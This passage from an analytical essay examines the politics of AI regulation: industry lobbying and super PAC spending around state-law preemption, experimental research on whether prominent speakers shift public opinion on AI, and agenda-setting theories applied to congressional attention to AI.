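American companies also complain about conflicting rules at home, where states pass their own AI laws. They prefer to solve this with *preemption*, a clause in a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter. Companies that complain of a "patchwork" of state laws want the federal law to set a ceiling that states can't go beyond, rather than a floor that lets them pass stricter rules.

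A company's support can depend on that clause. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company spends $10 million a year complying with each of five states' AI laws. A federal law that costs $20 million a year and replaces all five would save the company $30 million a year. The same law without preemption would add $20 million a year to its costs. The company would rationally lobby for the first version and against the second, even if both contained identical safety rules. Preemption also prevents states from passing stricter laws later, which may be worth more to the company than the immediate saving.

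Supporters of a federal law can offer to override state laws in exchange for companies' support, but that offer can lose them votes. The 2022 privacy bill would have overridden many state privacy laws, and Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House and a Californian, objected that it offered less protection than California's. NOTUS reports that efforts to limit state AI laws failed twice in Congress in 2025 because members of both parties opposed them. The news outlet also calls "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for blocking state laws. A leader who asks for such a framework may want strong federal rules or may only want the state rules gone.

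Anthropic's position differs from that of much of the industry. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit that "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards" (WYSU, 2026). Under that wording, the group could still support federal rules that override state laws, provided they are strong enough.

### Lobbying and election money

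AI companies and their investors also spend money on elections, often through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Of the two main networks, Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future's largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who co-founded a venture capital firm and gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First has significant backing from Anthropic.

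Totals for the industry's political spending differ widely because they count different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts what companies, executives and investors gave to political groups. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports what the super PACs then spent. Three other counts cover lobbying: POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026), and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

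| Amount | What it counts | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that do not disclose their donors | Before the November 2026 midterms | Campaign Legal Center |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | 2026 election cycle | Stan |
| Almost $130 million | Payments to Washington lobbyists for work related to AI | 2025 | Bloomberg Government |
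| About $37 million | Federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | January 2024 to September 2026 | POGO |
| $5.9 million | Federal lobbying by Meta | July to September 2026 | Gold |

Adding these rows together would count some money twice, because the gifts pay for the election spending and the lobbying figures overlap. The $79 million leaves out state elections, to which Meta alone has allocated $65 million, according to a New York Times report cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

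Lobbying totals don't show whether a company supported or opposed regulation. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 lobbying on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. It would have disclosed the same sum if it had lobbied to weaken those standards.

Election spending is better evidence of what AI companies want, because each political network picks its targets in public. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes Leading the Future as trying to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who push them. Its main target was Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First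 spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence that voters opposed regulation.

In the Bores race, the side that wanted more regulation spent nearly twice as much as its opponents, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The race took up a large part of both networks' budgets. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts their combined spending on it at $21.3 million, slightly less than the figures above imply, out of $50.7 million for all the primaries.

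Leading the Future's record of wins is less impressive than it looks. An article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office counted 25 primary winners among the 28 candidates the group had backed by then. But *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs won all their safe races, while most of their money in competitive races went to losers. Leading the Future's biggest competitive race of the general election was for the Senate in South Carolina. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham, whose Democratic opponent had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", and she lost.

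Donors had begun to pull back before the vote. Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter of 2026 (Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Brockman told OpenAI staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million and called the matter a distraction (Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. The money may still have deterred some legislators from sponsoring AI bills, an effect that would not show up in election results.

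This spending is some evidence against the view that OpenAI's leaders were simply sincere in 2023. Altman asked Congress to introduce licensing that year, and two years later OpenAI's president, Brockman, was financing a campaign against state regulation. Brockman's views may differ from Altman's, he gave his own money, and he could want federal rules while opposing state ones. But an account of the leadership's considered view that relies on Altman's testimony should also consider Brockman's donations.

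### The companies' replies and the bills they backed

Company leaders have several answers to the charge of self-interest. Altman told the senators in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). This answers the charge that he would profit from shares, but a chief executive also gains power and standing from a company's success. Altman also said that a new law should not stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source projects and researchers working at a small scale. Such an exemption would protect small firms only while they stayed small, so it would not protect a newcomer trying to catch up with OpenAI.

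Anthropic's leaders have kept asking for binding rules under a president who opposes such rules. In October 2026, a month after a round of warnings from AI executives, its co-founder Jack Clark compared companies operating without robust legislation to a race car without brakes on the streets at night (Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026)). Such statements carry some risk for a company that needs the administration's goodwill. Sledge reported that Anthropic also barred Public First Action from spending the company's gift on election campaigns. This restriction is weaker than it sounds, because a group that receives money for one purpose can move its other funds to another.

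The best evidence against the delay explanation is a company's support for a bill that would bind it. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, a safety and transparency law for frontier AI, in September 2025, days before the state legislature passed it. Meta supported the federal Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. The act requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request.

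Neither company gave up much by doing so. Anthropic already published safety documents of the kind that SB 53 requires, and Meta already banned such images. Their support therefore fits an attempt to shape the rules as well as it fits a sincere wish to be regulated. Anthropic's $20 million gift is harder to explain as self-interest, because the rules that Public First Action promotes would bind Anthropic too, though they would cost its rivals more if Anthropic already spends more on safety than they do.

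## Whether prominent speakers change public opinion

A company leader who privately wants light regulation can still persuade voters to want stricter regulation, because voters hear the leader's speeches but rarely see the lobbying. How much prominent speakers change voters' minds depends on how many people hear them and whether those people would have reacted differently to the same words from someone else.

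### Hearing a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller published the best-known account of elite influence in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. In his model, a person must first *receive* a message, by coming across it and understanding it, and then *accept* it. People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they also reject more of those that conflict with their values, because they know enough to notice the conflict. People answer poll questions from whatever considerations come to mind at that moment.

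The share of a group that changes its mind is therefore the probability of receiving the message multiplied by the probability of accepting it once received. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a former president calls for licences for AI models, and consider only voters who tend to distrust new regulation.

| How closely they follow politics | Receive | Accept | Change their minds | Receive after a week of headlines | Change their minds |
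|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8% | 0.95 | 9.5% |
| Now and then | 0.3 | 0.4 | 12% | 0.8 | 32% |
| Hardly ever | 0.05 | 0.6 | 3% | 0.4 | 24% |

If Zaller is right, the most attentive voters are the most likely to hear a public figure's call for AI regulation, but nine in ten of those who hear it reject it. As a result, they change their minds less than voters who follow politics now and then. The least attentive would be easy to persuade, but almost none of them hear the call. An open letter that only newspaper readers notice would therefore reach the people it is least likely to persuade. A week of headlines would hardly change the most attentive voters' opinions but would change those of the other two groups a great deal.

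Few people seem to have taken much notice of the best-known calls about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) examined online searches in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the international AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Search data are a crude measure, because people can hear a warning and agree with it without looking anything up. But the contrast suggests that news about particular victims drew more public attention than the signatures of famous scientists had.

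Research gives more support to the first half of Zaller's model, that politically aware people take in more political messages, than to the second, that they are better at resisting messages that conflict with their values. *The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais, 2005) tested both using interviews with 3,609 voters over the 47 days of Canada's 1988 election campaign, which the parties fought over a free trade agreement with the United States. Of the most politically aware third, 65% knew where the parties stood on ties with the United States, against 30% of the least aware third. But awareness did not make people better at resisting conflicting messages. Among voters predisposed against the agreement, the estimated probability of opposing it rose by 0.59 during the campaign for the least aware and by 0.43 for the most aware, whereas Zaller's model implies a larger rise for the most aware.

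One election can't refute a general theory, and the debate was so intense that even inattentive voters may have learned which side suited them. Still, Enns (2007), in *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion*, also challenged the idea that awareness makes much difference. He proposed that opinion changes about evenly across the public, and tested this on attitudes to the Vietnam War and defence spending. Zaller's multiplication of the two probabilities is therefore safer to rely on than any firm prediction about which voters' opinions will change most.

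In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, a reassessment of his book twenty years later, Zaller (2012) wrote that the evidence for leaders' influence on opinion had never been stronger. However, he accepted research by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz showing that people who adopt their leaders' positions give those positions little weight when they vote: "They parrot the party line, but do not vote it." A voter who supports AI licences in a poll because Obama does may never vote against a senator for opposing them.

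Zaller also conceded that influence runs in both directions, because politicians choose positions partly by guessing what voters will want. A senator who calls for AI rules after reading that most voters want them will appear to be leading public opinion when she is following it. Polls taken before and after a speech can't distinguish leading from following, but an experiment can, because the researchers decide at random who hears the speaker.

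### How much party leaders move opinion

Political scientists have run many experiments on *party cues*, the elite cues that tell people where a party or its leaders stand. In a typical experiment, researchers ask everyone the same policy question but tell only some of them what a party leader thinks. Any average difference between the groups' answers is the effect of the cue.

In *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, Tappin and Hewitt tested whether learning Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's positions changed people's opinions. In January 2021, they asked American adults about five issues, including foreign aid and a single-payer healthcare system, and on each issue randomly chose who would learn both men's positions. Learning these positions moved people towards their own side's leader by about half a point on a seven-point scale, or roughly 8%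 of its range. When 773 of the respondents answered again three days later, about half of the effect remained. It also remained among people who had not given an opinion the first time, so they weren't just repeating an earlier answer.

Half a point is probably a generous estimate for most speakers and issues. Tappin and Hewitt picked issues on which earlier research had found at least moderate effects, and few people are as well known as Trump and Obama. Their respondents also saw the cue right next to the question, while a voter who hears a politician on the news has to remember the position and connect it to the issue later. Cues mostly have modest effects in more natural settings. In an experiment with 12,177 Americans, researchers took 70 real news articles about political proposals and removed the party cues from one version of each. Readers of the two versions had similar opinions.

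*Do voters follow* uses four surveys of Norwegians, taken before, during and after their government's controversial 2014 proposal to ban street begging. Cues from parties about where they stood had modest effects on voters' opinions as the issue became prominent. When one party changed its position, its voters did not automatically change theirs.

The size of the effect also depends heavily on the issue. Tappin (2023), in *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, combined older data with a new experiment on 34 American policy issues. He estimated that the variation between issues is one third to two thirds as large as the total variation between published studies. So the half-point effect on questions about foreign aid and healthcare is not a reliable estimate of the effect Obama would have on a question about AI.

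Information about a policy can reduce the influence of cues. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, Bullock (2011) concluded from two experiments that people with some information about a policy respond to it at least as much as to their party's position. In *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, Tappin and Mckay (2026) found in two large experiments that such information weakens the influence of cues, but that thinking harder does not. A voter who knows only who supports a bill has little else to judge it by, even if she thinks carefully.

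According to a summary published by LSE (2019), Democrats were willing to support either sales taxes or income taxes, depending on their party's position, until researchers told them that sales taxes fall more heavily on the poor. Party cues also mattered less when people could easily see whether a policy was left-wing or right-wing.

Cues do not seem to stop people from responding to arguments either. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested 48 persuasive messages on 24 issues. Some respondents also learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. The messages persuaded these respondents about as much as they persuaded the others. MIT IDE's summary of the study, *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, explains that people treated the cue and the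 argument as separate pieces of evidence and combined them. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reran the analysis and got the same result. If AI is like those issues, a Republican who learns that Trump opposes a safety law will still give some weight to a good argument for it.

It is less clear how people react to a leader they dislike. Tappin and Hewitt summarise earlier research as showing that people move away from the positions of parties they oppose. Their own experiment can't confirm this, because respondents always saw Trump and Obama disagreeing and might have been following one or reacting against the other. Another pair of experiments separated the two reactions by randomly varying whether Americans were told that each party's leader supported or opposed the Mountain Valley Pipeline, a natural gas project. In the first experiment,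 the position of the other party's leader had no effect on partisans' support for the pipeline. Prominent speakers may therefore provoke a backlash, but they don't always do so.

### Does the speaker matter when the subject is AI?

Most experiments on attitudes to AI vary the message without naming a speaker. They can help someone decide what to say, but they can't show how much Obama or Hinton would change a message's effect by delivering it. To measure that, researchers have to give several groups the same message and attribute it to a different person in each group.

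*How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) describes an experiment within a representative survey of Americans. Mitts and Raviv preregistered the experiment, publishing their plan before they collected the data. They randomly varied both the content of a media message and its source. The messages covered racial bias in automated decisions, the automation of jobs, and the social effects of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They then measured support for policies regulating AI, partly through questions designed to resemble real political behaviour. The abstract does not give the results, so it does not yet show how much a speaker influences public opinion.

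*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports results from another preregistered experiment, with 2,142 people recruited to represent the US population. One group read nothing. The others read a short text, attributed to either a scientist or a journalist, about either the environmental benefits or the environmental harms of AI. All respondents then rated how likely they were to support stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, from −100 to 100.

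People who read nothing averaged about 42, so they already leaned towards regulation. Reading about AI's drawbacks raised support by 5.4 points, and reading about the benefits lowered it by 4.2, although the second effect was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The same texts changed people's beliefs about AI far more than their views on regulation. On another 200-point scale, those who read about the drawbacks became 29.4 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on the environment.

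The messenger made almost no difference. The positive text shifted beliefs about the environment by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 20.7 when it came from a journalist. The messenger had a significant effect on only one of the many outcomes Brodeur and colleagues measured, whether people would prefer a refrigerator with AI.

This is decent evidence that a scientific title adds little to a clear message. However, the experiment split its 2,142 respondents into five groups, so it could have missed a small difference between messengers. The journalist was also reporting scientists' findings, which made the two sources more alike than their titles suggest. Neither source was a famous, polarizing figure, so the experiment was not designed to test whether fame or party loyalty makes a public call persuasive.

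### What experiments on the message have found

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, came closest to testing the effect of a politician's speech. In October and November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement about AI and automation by a fictitious politician, and a comparison group read none. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted growth and promised to promote the technology. A balanced version combined the two. Because the politician had no reputation, only the message varied.

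In the comparison group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised that by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The statements had the most effect on people who started with the opposite view, which brought opinions closer together.

These effects are larger than a real speech would produce, because respondents had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue. In Zaller's terms, that pushed the probability of receiving the message close to 1. If only 30% of the public heard and understood a similar speech, the same reaction would raise demand for intervention by about 2 points (0.3 × 6.7).

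Even that effect might not last. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later and found no remaining differences between the groups. The US presidential election and the collapse of the German government had happened in between, so respondents had heard a lot of other political news. A call that a prominent figure repeats for months might have a more lasting effect than one statement in a survey, but the experiment gives no reason to expect much from a single speech.

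Respondents in the experiment could also say that they wanted to sign an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org. In the comparison group, 45% were willing to sign one, but only about 3% of the whole sample did so. The optimistic statement lowered willingness to sign by 3.0 percentage points and the balanced one by 3.5. The pessimistic statement, which most resembles a call for regulation, had no significant effect.

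Battiston and his co-authors conclude that politicising AI reduces people's willingness to mobilise, but only two of their three statements had this effect. The third, which would interest a campaigner for regulation most, made more people want politicians to act but did not make more people willing to sign a petition.

Some critics of the extinction statement feared that warnings of a distant catastrophe would distract the public from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or AI's benefits. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic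 Future Scenarios*, headlines about catastrophe increased fear of catastrophe, but people remained more worried about bias and job losses. So although the extinction statement may have failed to start a mass movement, it probably didn't draw the public's attention away from people campaigning about present harms.

To find out which messages would make people act, Trippenbach and his co-authors showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

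This method ranks messages against each other and has no control group that saw no message, so the worst message might still persuade people and the best might not. It also relies on people predicting their own behaviour. Two of the four people who ran the test work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and the result supports the strategy they recommend. But the result is also slightly awkward for them, because they regard extinction as a serious danger and the public finds it the least compelling reason to act.

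Another experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), told some Americans about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republicans, to test whether people excuse their own side. It measured support for halting AI, but a voter who turns against AI because the other party misused it is reacting to the misuse, not to anyone's advice.

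| Experiment on AI | Who delivers the message | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Mitts and Raviv | Different media sources | Speaker and message |
| Brodeur and colleagues | A scientist or a journalist | Speaker and message |
| Battiston and colleagues | An invented politician | Message only |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Nobody in particular (headlines) | Message only |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Nobody in particular | Message only |
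| *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* | Nobody in particular | Which party misused AI |

None of these experiments has reported the effect of a named public figure calling for AI regulation. The best available estimate has to combine the party-cue experiments, which used famous speakers on other subjects, with the AI experiments, which mostly used no speaker. Both sets suggest that the average effect on the general public is a few percentage points at most, and smaller after a few weeks.

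### What the public already wants

Most people favoured regulating AI before any particular celebrity called for it. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. On average, respondents in all seven countries strongly agreed that AI requires regulation, and agreement was highest in China, Britain and the United States. Support did not differ significantly by political ideology, but it was higher among people who thought AI was risky and among older, richer and better educated people.

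Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulations. Respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This gap was about four times as large as either the preference for government over company control or the preference for international over national rules. US respondents preferred government control but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

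Demand for new rules looks even stronger in Britain. The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* quotes polling in which 89% of people wanted an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers, and only 15% thought there was already enough regulation.

But people who support regulation don't necessarily care much about it, and they may vote on other issues. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and his co-authors report that respondents ranked AI below unemployment, mental health, war and climate change as a problem facing society.

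### Where a cue still has room to work

The more people already support AI regulation, the fewer a public figure can win over. Suppose 80% of voters already want regulation and a famous speaker persuades one in ten of the rest. Support rises by only 2 points, to 82%. If support had started at 30%, persuading one in ten of the rest would have added 7 points. When support is high, the people who remain unpersuaded may also be the hardest to convince, since they have resisted a view that most people around them hold.

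This limit applies to support for regulation in general. Polls on specific measures show more room for opinion to change. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, for example, one group of 1,477 respondents liked the Republican Party much better than the Democratic Party on average, and about 41% of them agreed that governments should immediately stop and forbid the development and use of powerful AI for the time being. With opinion so evenly split, a trusted figure could in principle move many people either way.

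Most voters also know too little about the details of AI regulation to have firm views on them. Battiston and his co-authors offered respondents money for picking the correct description of how large language models work from three options. Only 24% did, fewer than the third expected from random guessing. On questions like whether developers should need a licence or only have to publish their safety tests, voters may have little to rely on except who supports each side. The tax example suggests that a party could persuade its supporters to take either side on such a question, at least until someone explains what each option would do.

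A public figure's call may also make regulation a higher priority for voters. Suppose that 80% of voters support regulation but only 3% consider AI one of the country's most important problems. If a campaign doubled the 3% without changing the 80%, a poll on support would show no effect. Yet a politician has more to fear from 6% of voters who might change their vote over AI than from 80% who mildly support regulation. None of the experiments that varied who spoke about AI has reported an effect on priority, so this kind of influence is plausible but not demonstrated. The closest test is willingness to sign the petitions, which the statement calling for protection did not increase.

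Finally, a speaker could divide people who previously agreed. Suppose an electorate is half Democrats and half Republicans, and AI regulation has the support of 80% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans. A prominent Democrat then begins campaigning for it. If support rises to 85% among Democrats and falls to 65% among Republicans, overall support drops from 77.5% to 75%, but the gap between the parties grows from 5 points to 20. A bill that needs votes from both parties would be harder to pass than the overall figure suggests.

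*How new issues become polarized*, a study of American legislators, found broad early support for AI regulation in both parties and attributed it partly to the lack of established cues from the parties about what their supporters should think. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, ideology still made no difference to ordinary people's support for regulation in December 2025.

On some narrower questions, though, a partisan gap already exists. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that supporters of the Democratic Party in the United States and the Greens in Germany were more likely than others to support four forms of moderating what AI systems produce, including measures for safety and against bias. The paper cites this as a sign that party leaders help to shape opinion, because the pattern matches what those parties' politicians say. But the survey didn't vary what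 respondents heard, and people who already worry about bias may simply be more likely to support the Democrats or the Greens.

How much a call divides people probably depends on who makes it. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended his model to citizens who hear two opposing messages. He expected opinion to split along party lines, especially among attentive voters, when the messages are about equally prominent and each is backed by a different party. A statement from Obama alone is easy to associate with one party, and Republicans who dislike him may oppose the policy because he supports it. The superintelligence statement is harder to associate with one party because both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed it. A mixed list of names may persuade no more people than Obama would, but it gives neither party's supporters an obvious reason to reject the idea.

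## Whether statements put AI on the legislative agenda

A public call for regulation can persuade a committee chair to hold a hearing on AI even if it doesn't change voters' opinions. Legislators have time for only a few of the problems people bring them, so getting their attention has some value even if no law follows. Political scientists have two well-known theories of how issues get that attention, and in both, prominent statements play only a limited role.

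### Kingdon's policy window

The political scientist John Kingdon published his theory in the 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes it as three "streams" that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should fix, often because of an accident or complaints about an existing programme. In the policy stream, experts and officials work out proposals, and the ones that survive tend to be technically workable. The politics stream consists of elections, changes in the public mood and pressure from interest groups.

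An issue gets serious attention when the streams meet, so that a recognised problem, an available proposal and favourable politics coincide. Kingdon called this short period a *policy window*. Someone usually has to bring the streams together, and he called such people policy entrepreneurs. One example is a senator's aide who has held on to a draft bill for three years and brings it out the week after a scandal.

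On this theory, a prominent statement on its own can affect the problem stream and perhaps the public mood. The 2023 extinction statement is a nearly pure example because it proposed no policy. Its organisers acted as what the political scientist Åsa Knaggård calls *problem brokers*, people who work to have something recognised as a public problem without offering a solution. Kingdon's theory implies that such a statement leads to a law only if other people have a bill ready and political conditions favour it. Company leaders can do more. Signé cites research arguing that large technology companies work in all three streams, since they can draw attention to a problem, present their own products as the solution and pay for lobbying.

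Signé reports the political scientist Thomas Birkland's finding that focusing events, such as crises and accidents, do not automatically open a policy window. Their effect depends largely on whether the public was already interested, whether the cause and the harm are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to campaign. A future catastrophe described in an open letter has no victims yet, and the letter's signatories disagree about what would cause it.

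### Baumgartner and Jones on long stability and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones wanted to explain why most policies hardly change for years and then change a great deal at once. Their 1993 explanation, *punctuated equilibrium theory*, relies on the idea of a *policy monopoly*, in which a stable group of people controls both how everyone understands an issue and who has access to the institutions that decide it. The monopoly breaks down when new people get into those institutions, usually with a different understanding of the issue.

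If officials think of AI as a matter of research funding and competition with China, committees on commerce and defence will handle it and invite engineers and generals to testify. If people start to see AI as a danger to children, other committees can claim the subject and invite parents and doctors. Their hearings produce news, which attracts more legislators, and attention can grow very quickly.

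This theory predicts that most statements will achieve nothing and a few will appear to achieve a lot, depending on how secure the monopoly is when they are published. A letter with 50 names may succeed a few years after one with 50,000 failed, if the monopoly has weakened in the meantime. Signatories can offer a new way of understanding the issue, but they don't control who has access to the institutions that decide it.

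Both theories are easier to apply to the past than to the future. Once the outcome is known, anyone can say that a letter succeeded because the window was open or failed because it was closed. Signé lists this as a standing criticism of Kingdon, whose critics ask whether his theory yields testable hypotheses or only describes events.

### How researchers measure attention

Researchers measure attention by counting news articles, witnesses at hearings, bills, mentions in debates, and legislators' posts on social media. The activities they count take different amounts of effort. An aide can write a post in five minutes, while a hearing takes weeks of staff time.

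These counts don't show whether the attention favours regulation. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, counts 58 AI-related federal regulations for 2025. They include two orders by President Trump, one to remove barriers to AI development and one to challenge state AI laws in court.

To find out whose attention comes first, researchers often use *vector autoregression*, a method that predicts each series of counts from the past values of all of them. For two series it needs two equations. Let p(t) be the number of posts about AI by the public in week t, and c(t) the number by members of Congress:

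c(t) = a₁ + b₁ × c(t−1) + d₁ × p(t−1) + e₁(t)

p(t) = a₂ + b₂ × p(t−1) + d₂ × c(t−1) + e₂(t)

The a terms are constants, the b terms measure how far each series depends on its own previous week, the d terms measure how far it depends on the other series' previous week, and the e terms are whatever the model fails to predict. If d₁ is clearly different from zero, last week's public posts help to predict this week's posts by Congress, even after allowing for what Congress was already posting. If, in addition, d₂ is close to zero, Congress follows the public.

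Suppose, using invented numbers, that the public's weekly posts, in thousands, follow p(t) = 10 + 0.5 × p(t−1), and Congress's weekly posts, counted individually, follow c(t) = 2 + 0.5 × c(t−1) + 0.1 × p(t−1). Without outside shocks, the series settle at 20,000 public posts and 8 congressional posts a week. Then one week something adds 10,000 public posts.

| Week | Public posts (thousands) | Posts by Congress |
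|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 8 |
| 0 | 30 | 8 |
| 1 | 25 | 9 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 9 |
| 3 | 21.25 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 8.5 |

The burst eventually leads to four extra posts by Congress. An equally sudden burst of posts by Congress would lead to no extra public posts, because d₂ is zero.

But a positive d₁ does not show that public posts influence Congress. Suppose a company releases a striking new model. The public posts about it that evening, while congressional offices take until the following week to approve a statement. The calculation will give a positive d₁ even if nobody in Congress has read the public posts, because both groups were reacting to the model at different speeds. Congress can even prompt the public posts that come before its own. If a committee announces a hearing, people may post about it the week before, and their posts will then predict what senators post on the day. Researchers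 can add further series, such as news coverage, but this only accounts for the causes they thought to measure.

### Who led whom in Congress before ChatGPT

The most thorough study of this kind on AI is *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), by the political scientist Daniel Schiff. He collected 4.9 million public posts on Twitter with the hashtag "#AI", 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keyword lists to identify posts about AI's ethics, its economic benefits ("innovation") and competition between countries.

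Schiff first compared posts from the same week. When public posts rose by one standard deviation, a fairly typical swing, Congress posted about 1.5 more times than its weekly average of 6.7, a 22% increase. The same increase in Congress's posts was associated with only 2.4% more public posts. Schiff takes this difference as a sign that the public influences Congress and that hidden common causes are less likely.

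The gap between the two percentages is weaker evidence than it looks, because a correlation within the same week is the same in both directions. The percentages differ largely because a count of six or seven posts a week varies more, relative to its average, than a count of 31,000. Schiff's significance tests fit this reading, with almost identical p-values in the two directions (0.003 and 0.002).

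The vector autoregression is better evidence because it uses the order of events. Schiff included attention to AI from the public, Congress and the New York Times, along with each one's values from the two previous weeks. The public's posts accounted for about 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, while Congress had no such effect on the public. The New York Times had a weaker, borderline effect on Congress. Schiff contrasts this with research by Barberá and colleagues on 100 policy topics, in which the general public's attention did not lead Congress's.

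Public posts about innovation predicted congressional posts about innovation, but Schiff found no significant effect for ethics or international competition. The public may still have influenced congressional posts about ethics. The estimated same-week increase was 13% for ethics and 20% for innovation, and with only about two congressional posts a week on ethics, Schiff could easily have missed a real effect.

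A simpler comparison supports Schiff's conclusion better. Between 2017 and 2019, the share of AI posts that mentioned ethics grew from almost nothing to about half in Congress, but only from 5–6% to 8% among the public. Something other than these public posts must have drawn Congress's attention to ethics, and prominent scientists and campaigners are plausible candidates. But Schiff did not count their statements separately, so his study can't show whether they had any effect.

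His "public" is also unusual, because people who write "#AI" in their posts are probably keener on the technology than most voters. The effect was small in absolute terms, at one or two extra posts a week from a Congress of 535 voting members.

### What federal documents made of early warnings

Prominent people were already warning about AI in the 2010s. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) looked for traces of such warnings in 63 AI strategy documents that the federal government published or selected between 2016 and 2020. He read about 2,300 pages and labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions and events they mentioned.

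The documents hardly mentioned the concerns of experts and public figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, although the press had covered these concerns widely. Nearly 96% of the 274 mentions of focusing events were of events that Schiff classed as traditional, such as technical advances, military developments and AI victories in games. The rest were of scandals and protests. Schiff also classed "expert concerns" as traditional, so the 96% doesn't measure how far officials ignored the warnings.

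Ethics came up in 57 of the 63 documents, but mostly in introductions and mission statements. Innovation was the dominant theme in 40 documents and ethics in 12. More than half of the proposed solutions called for cooperation, research and adoption, better access to data, or a larger skilled workforce. Schiff suggests two explanations that fit Kingdon's theory. Officials may have seen no technically workable solution to many ethical problems, or they may have found the available ones, such as strict regulation, unacceptable. In either case, the problem appeared in the government's documents without a proposal to address it.

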